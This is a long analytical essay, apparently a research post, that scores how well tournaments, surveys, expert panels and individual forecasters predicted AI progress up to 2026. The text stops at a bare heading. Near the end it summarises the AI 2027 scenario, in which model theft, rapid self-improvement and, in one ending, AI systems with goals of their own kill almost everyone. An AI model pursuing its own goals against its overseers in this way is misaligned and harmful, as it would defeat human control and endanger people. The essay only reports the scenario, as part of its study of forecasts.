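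A simple comparison of errors would favour the people who answered late. A respondent who said 25% in early December would have missed the final score of 40.7% by 15.7 points, and one who said 33% in January would have missed it by 7.7. But a baseline forecast of "no change" would have missed by 38.7 points in early December and by only 15.7 in January. The early respondent's error would have been 59% smaller than the baseline's and the late respondent's 51% smaller, so the early forecast was arguably more impressive even though its error was twice as large.

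Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood and counts the time before a person's first forecast as zero. A person who joins halfway through can therefore earn at most half of what the same forecast would have earned from the start. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by other people. This adjusts for the difficulty of the question and for most of what was known at the time.

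This method fails just after big news. The first person to answer after the o3 announcement would have been compared with 11 people who hadn't seen it, and would have earned credit for reading the news. For the FrontierMath question, it would be better to split the respondents at 20 December, the date of the announcement, and compare each person only with others who answered on the same side of it.

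## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its results by 2025

The tournament that produced the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts for Olympiad gold avoids several of these comparison problems because its participants answered questions from one list, gave probabilities, and stopped forecasting on the same day. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published in September 2025, scores the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year.

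### How the tournament worked

Ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* shortly before this tournament. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for distant ones. The organisers therefore asked about several time horizons at once, which their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, lists as under three years, ten years, and 30 years or more.

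Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
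3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Everyone had to estimate the long-run risks. Each person also received a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more, so two participants' short-run scores may be based on different questions.

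*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) gives the total as 59 questions, while the institute counts 172. The institute is probably counting each date separately. For example, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes one question about how much will be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and other prizes for good explanations. For questions that won't resolve for decades, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it can't be used to check whether the view they converge on is correct.

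The expert group had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and nine in climate, plus 15 who studied long-run risks in general. They weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement focuses heavily on existential risk. Among the experts, 51% dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject or open to arguments about catastrophe.

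### The AI questions

Both groups expected too little progress on the four AI tests for which the Forecasting Research Institute published probabilities, and the superforecasters were further out on every one. In this table, "domain experts" are the AI specialists:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
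| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The first three questions asked for a number, so each percentage is presumably the probability a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster would average 50% on that measure over many questions, not 100%, because half of all results should be above her median. On the three benchmarks alone, the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%.

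If the three results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a one-in-eight chance of averaging as low as the experts' 30%, and less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters' 12%. But all three benchmarks test language models, which improved on many tasks at once. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be 30% and 12%. So the experts' benchmark forecasts could easily have been well calibrated. The superforecasters' forecasts probably weren't, though three correlated results aren't enough to be sure.

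Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper describe that contest, which Steinhardt set up in mid-2021, in *Language models surprised us* (2023). The superforecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. For MMLU they predicted 57%, and the result was 68%.

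The paper with the 50% score appeared on 29 June 2022, and participants in the institute's tournament could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Although they had four months to account for the jump, the superforecasters among them still predicted too little progress.

Expertise in machine learning did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters in his 2021 contest did. His next forecasts, from mid-2022, were much better. A year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He thought the machine-learning researchers in the institute's tournament had also forecast the two benchmarks reasonably well, which fits the calculation above.

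The experts had no such advantage on the cost of training AI. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The researcher Lukas Finnveden wrote in a comment under Cotra and Piper's post that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them during the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Finnveden thought the experts' initial figures were already too low and their revised ones looked much worse.

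Arguments for low figures included claims that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that big companies were cutting costs, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the growth in model size. Kokotajlo took the low forecasts as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters, who in his experience defer to each other a lot. Groupthink among superforecasters may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the experts gave up a better forecast for a worse one. On this question, debate seems to have spread the superforecasters' error to the experts instead of correcting it.

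### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions, but their overall accuracy was nearly identical to that of experts answering within their own fields. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and wasn't statistically significant.

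On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic and the experts' medians were further from the truth:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts may have outperformed the superforecasters on AI because they knew more about it, but these results suggest they may instead have expected faster change in whatever technology they worked on. Specialists with that tendency would forecast well only when their field moved quickly. The same tendency would produce both the AI and the climate results, though the AI and climate specialists were different people, and two climate questions are too few to establish that it is general.

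The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with educated members of the public and with two mechanical baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants did not beat either baseline. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

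"No change" would still have been a poor forecast for AI. It would have missed all the progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY that surprised the participants, and ruled out the Olympiad medal. A single accuracy score for 38 questions combines AI, where a great deal changed, with subjects where little did.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move a typical individual from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend. A median cancels errors that point in different directions, so it helps little when most people err in the same direction, as they did on AI benchmarks and hydrogen.

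### What the results show about superforecasters and AI

The four AI tests favour the AI experts, but how strongly depends on how correlated the questions are. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.8 between the questions, the ratio falls to 3.4 to 1. Both figures are approximate because, for the three benchmarks, they compare the chances of reaching a score rather than hitting it exactly. The four tests also leave out the other AI indicators among the 38 questions.

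The small number of experts is a further weakness. Only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about AI timelines, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The median of such a small group can be erratic. In the tournament, five AI specialists gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. In a survey after it ended, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. More specialists may have answered the benchmark questions, but if not, replacing two or three of them could have changed the experts' medians substantially.

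Four related benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about which of the two groups forecast better. They are stronger evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI, because superforecasters erred in the same direction in 2021 and 2022, the second time after a clear warning. But the 2021 and 2022 contests shared two benchmarks, and all the results come from one unusually fast period for language models.

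Nobody updated these forecasts after October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines, where they could revise as news arrived. The tournament tested their forecasts at one moment, up to three years ahead, in an unfamiliar technical field.

It is reasonable to assume that superforecasters' AI capability forecasts from that period were too low, and to stop preferring them to AI specialists' forecasts. Forecasts made since then may need a different correction, because people who saw their predictions fail may have changed their methods, as Steinhardt did within a year.

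### Views on long-run risk

The tournament's main purpose was to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and here the two groups were far apart. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris these estimates for the period to 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
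| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on the last row, where geological and astronomical records supply a base rate, so the experts didn't give higher numbers to everything. The groups were also fairly close on when an advanced AI system would exist, with medians of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The definition required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly.

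Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's mind about the risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. Some participants say instead that they were tired after months of work by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions.

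On some questions, the experts disagreed more by the end of the tournament. For the probability that Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the spread of the AI specialists' estimates tripled, while the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42%. There were only five specialists, so one person changing their estimate could account for much of the increase.

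### Short-run accuracy and risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was related to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A consistent relationship would have been some guide to the long-run dispute, but all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and calculated the median risk estimate in each, with a 95% interval found by repeatedly resampling the participants.

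This is unsurprising, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even though the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was eight times as high. Any quarter of the accuracy ranking would therefore contain a mix of both groups.

However, a sample of this size would miss a weak relationship. If the calculation included all 169 people, a true correlation would have to be about 0.21 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. For the 32 AI specialists alone, it would have to be about 0.48.

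Even a small correlation of 0.2 could mean a large difference in risk estimates between more and less accurate forecasters, because people's estimates vary so much. If one standard deviation in those estimates is a factor of ten, the typical estimate in the most accurate quarter would be about three times as high as in the least accurate quarter, or about a third as high. The institute's test would miss a correlation of that size about one time in four.

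Luck weakens the test further. Each person's accuracy score is based on at most 38 questions, many of them related, so it measures lasting skill imperfectly. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the observed correlation would be half the true one. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as 0.1, and the test would fail to detect it about three times in four. The result is good evidence against a strong relationship, but it does not rule out a modest one in either direction.

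The choice of questions also matters, because a score that includes hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons may have little to do with judgement about AI. On the four AI tests, the group with the higher risk estimates also gave the more accurate forecasts, so a correlation based only on AI questions might not be zero. But there were few such questions, and they may not have separated the two camps well. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were, and gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If people with opposite views of 2100 make similar forecasts for 2024, the 2024 results can do little to show whose view of 2100 is more accurate.

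The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes the Bostrom question and questions about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The institute plans to test again whether accuracy correlates with particular views on risk, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. More resolved questions will make each person's accuracy score less dependent on luck, but there will still be at most 169 participants.

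## Surveys and expert panels that forecast 2025 and 2026

The participants in the 2022 tournament made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. Three other groups made forecasts at least two years after its release: more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey that winter, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. Although these groups had far more evidence about language models than the 2022 participants, they mostly expected less progress than occurred in 2026, especially in mathematics.

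### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they already followed AI. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey question defined this as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

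The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The figures in brackets are the best scores after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, partway through the survey.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
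| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Epoch AI judged that the median benchmark forecasts were mostly right, though this was before it corrected the OSWorld result upwards. With the corrected figure, the respondents were almost exact on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. That is still a good record for a year of such large gains. On RE-Bench, for example, the median human expert scores 0.66 in eight hours and an expert at the 90th percentile scores 1.22. The respondents correctly expected AI to go from just below the median score to just below the 90th-percentile score within a year.

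The survey's combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because two groups of forecasters erred in opposite directions. About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the o3 announcement, and their median was more than 16 points too low. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also guessed too high in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and blamed the error partly on reading too much into o3.

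Some of the other errors began with a wrong starting figure. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks because the scores would attract scrutiny.

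The starting figure for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Binksmith and colleagues explain that o3's 71.7% allowed five attempts at each problem, while the question counted only single attempts. The best qualifying score in December 2024 was 62%. Yet some respondents reasoned from about 72% and argued that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum once they reach that level. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the final score wasn't closer to 90%, but the result is less puzzling if the starting figure is 62%. The median forecast was 16 points above o3's figure, and the same gain from 62% would give 78%, close to the actual 80.9%.

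An outdated starting figure explains less of the error on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the roughly $6.4 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together had by the end of 2024 gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The question text also included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025, which implied a higher annualised figure by December. The median forecast of $16 billion for all three companies was therefore not far above what OpenAI had projected for itself.

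Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower when revenue is growing. Epoch AI checked the 33 explanations that respondents gave for their revenue forecasts. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, so this confusion probably wasn't the main cause.

The respondents erred in the other direction on public opinion, overestimating concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Leaving aside the questions on dangerous abilities, the respondents predicted benchmark scores fairly well but revenue and public concern badly. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

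### Short and longer timelines

Respondents to the survey gave both a timeline and benchmark forecasts, which allows a direct test of whether people with short timelines forecast better. Epoch AI divided them into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, where higher is better. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference in averages at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

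Eli Lifland chose the scoring method, but neither Epoch AI's review nor the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the formula. The scores run from about −6 to 2, and both groups average close to zero. This would fit a rule that compares each person with the other respondents, as Metaculus's Peer score does, and that can subtract more for a confident mistake than it can add for a good forecast. Only about 40% of those who answered a benchmark question added a valid range, so the method must also have had a way to score people who gave a single number.

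The gap of 0.073 and the p-value of 0.39 are enough to estimate the standard error, at about 0.085, without the formula. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from 0.09 in favour of the short timelines to 0.24 in favour of the longer ones. If each group had about 190 people, individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, so even a gap of 0.24 would be small compared with the differences between people in the same group.

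This calculation treats the people as the sample, but they all answered the same five questions about the same year. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so they would have done better relative to the others if progress had been faster, and worse if it had been slower. The 2025 results fell between the two groups' forecasts, and a single year can't show which group would do better in most years.

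The test also provides little evidence about sceptics, because hardly anyone in the survey held a timeline like Erdil's, let alone thought that current methods would stall. Since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s.

The AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts suggest the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. But people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the results fit their timelines too. The two groups disagree mostly about what happens after the benchmarks, which has yet to be tested.

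Three AI Futures Project staff members appear on the leaderboard under their own names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 people who, like him, answered before the o3 announcement. All three did worst on a benchmark where they expected more progress than occurred. These are good results, though Lifland, who works with them, resolved the questions and chose how to score them. He kept his own entry anonymous for that reason. Most of the outcomes were published numbers, which limited his room to favour anyone.

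### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, although she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also forecast revenue of about $17 billion. Her rank shows only that most other respondents made larger errors.

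She pointed out that her errors ran opposite to the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. At first she thought she had missed on revenue because she had misread the question as asking for the year's total, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised that she had expected revenue to triple and had simply multiplied the starting value by three, so the misreading had made no difference.

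In January 2026, her median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. She started from the trend of 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she went higher because growth might have sped up recently.

Seven weeks later, Cotra revised her guess to more than 100 hours, far outside that range. She explained the change in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after its predecessor. METR's estimate of 12 hours for it was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to make the model fail. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least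 some of the time. Cotra doubted that METR could build enough longer tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year, so it may never be possible to score her revised forecast.

Her January list also had five pairs of tasks. She was about 80% confident that AI would manage the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026, and gave the harder one about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed them as of 13 August:

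| Field | Easier task (about 80%) | Status | Harder task (about 20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
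| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as one of her favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. A simple count of successes supports this less strongly. Her probabilities imply about five successes among the ten tasks by 31 December, or about three by mid-August if they arrived at an even rate. The actual number by then was three or four, depending on how one counts the mathematics paper. The count doesn't reflect how comfortably AI passed some of the tests, which she may have had in mind. In June, for instance, Anthropic's model Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50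 hours, close to the time a child would need.

She graded the list herself, with help from Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and the two models disagreed on how to grade the birthday party task. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier than most for AI.

She expected a score of about 80% on the original FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, and combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies. The best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). She therefore underestimated benchmark progress in 2026, after overestimating it in 2025. Her median revenue forecast will probably be too low for a second year, although the range she gave for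 the middle 60% of outcomes, $60 billion to $300 billion, was wide enough to allow for that.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions about once a month and sometimes repeats old ones. Repeated surveys make it easier to judge a forecaster who misses in one direction one year and in the other direction the next, which is hard to do from a single survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and for most quantities they gave a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median.

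In the first three 2025 surveys, the experts expected more progress than the public did. Their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, against the public's 50%. They expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists did not differ consistently in their forecasts.

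The experts behind these medians disagreed a lot. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, across all the questions where the two could be separated.

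The institute that runs the panel misdescribed another early result when it reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A person who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, even if she thought rapid progress was impossible. The institute corrected the wording of its report. The forecast can be scored against the panel's actual vote in 2030, but it can't be compared with anyone's probability of rapid progress.

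Only a few of the panel's forecasts can be checked so far. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability in METR's tests by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

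The experts had in effect forecast that the long-run trend would continue, so they weren't being especially cautious. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, close to the trend that Cotra used, it would grow from 1.5 hours in late April to about 3.4 hours at the end of December, which was exactly their median forecast. A single model produced most of that increase in under three weeks.

In the same survey, panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who had also answered in mid-2025, the experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They forecast that AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts forecast 2030. The superforecasters'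 median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but on these questions they no longer do. A correction based on that tournament may not suit their newer forecasts, though nobody can yet tell whether the newer forecasts are more accurate.

### How the panel's forecasts compare with events

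In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with what had happened. The largest gap was on FrontierMath. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best AI score reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 75%, which AI passed more than three years early. Fewer than a quarter of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

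The panel also did much worse here than the respondents to the AI Digest survey, who were mostly junior and self-selected. More than six months before the panel's forecasts, the survey respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025, while the panel's typical member expected less than that by the end of 2026. Part of the difference may come from the starting value, because Epoch AI's own score for o3 was lower than the OpenAI figure that late AI Digest respondents saw, but this can't explain most of it.

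Another benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, tests competitive programming. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The panel came closer on how much people use AI at work, though it seems to have underestimated the level of use and may have overestimated its growth. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues note that panelists had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper, and that the revised paper implies 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, usage grew by about 40%, while the panelists had expected it to double.

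Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies, but he thinks that may prove too high.

From comparisons like these, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He counts three of his own panel forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as much too low. He is scoring himself, and he chose which questions to discuss. He also had a reason to look for evidence that forecasts had been too low, because some readers had dismissed as hype his March 2025 argument that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. However, he lists his own errors with their numbers,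 which most commentators don't do.

Checking forecasts before their deadline creates a less obvious bias, because a record score can exceed a forecast early but can't be confirmed to fall short of it until the deadline. A review in October of forecasts for December can therefore identify underestimates but can't yet confirm overestimates. For example, nobody can mark Todd's revenue forecast wrong until the year is over. This bias doesn't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%, but it is a reason to wait for all the results before saying how often the panel was too low.

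Forecasts that little would change are also easy to leave out of such a comparison. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there haven't been any. The underestimates were mainly of benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to other panelists. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older, slower trend, and he often chose a number halfway between the two. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points a year. At low scores, progress is closer to a constant multiple, so a forecaster who has just seen a score go from 2% to 4% should expect it to reach 8% next, rather than 6%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better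 afterwards.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest error, measured in years, came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had all published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

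Half of the probability in a forecast lies before its median, so the median alone isn't enough to tell how surprised the researchers should have been. A researcher who gave a 50% chance of a solution by 2054, and thought the chance was the same every year, would have given about 4% by September 2026. On the same assumption, the LEAP experts' median of 60% by 2040 implies 6% or 7% by September 2026, though their condition was easier to meet because it also counted substantial help to human mathematicians. The real figures may have been lower, because most people would probably have put less probability on the first years. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, and calls that "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

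Half the respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AI to surpass human workers at every cognitive task by 2030. They didn't forecast open problems, but research mathematics is presumably one of those tasks. Assuming an equal chance each year, that implies a probability of close to 20% by September 2026, about five times the figure that published researchers gave the same winter. The people with short timelines, most of them junior, clearly had the better forecast on this question.

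It is weaker evidence that they are right about 2030, because AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in most other work. In the same summer that AI was settling dozens of open mathematical questions, Cotra could find no case of an AI organising a wedding and wasn't sure that one had organised a child's birthday party.

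## Forecasters who expected fast progress

The survey panels mostly expected too little of AI in 2026, but a smaller group publicly predicted far more and gave dates. The group includes the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, as well as Aschenbrenner and the heads of several AI companies. Many of those dates have passed. Much of what the group forecast for 2025 happened later or in a narrower form than they predicted, and some of it didn't happen at all.

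### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The story begins a few weeks after its publication in April 2025. In 2025 and 2026 the company's AI agents get better at programming and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 the agents come close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals the leading model. AI systems then improve themselves so quickly that within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task.

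The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its AI under control. Lifland, a co-author, explained in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the team feared a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, about the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have taken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the 2025 scenario, so this isn't an outside review.

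### Scenario, most likely year and median

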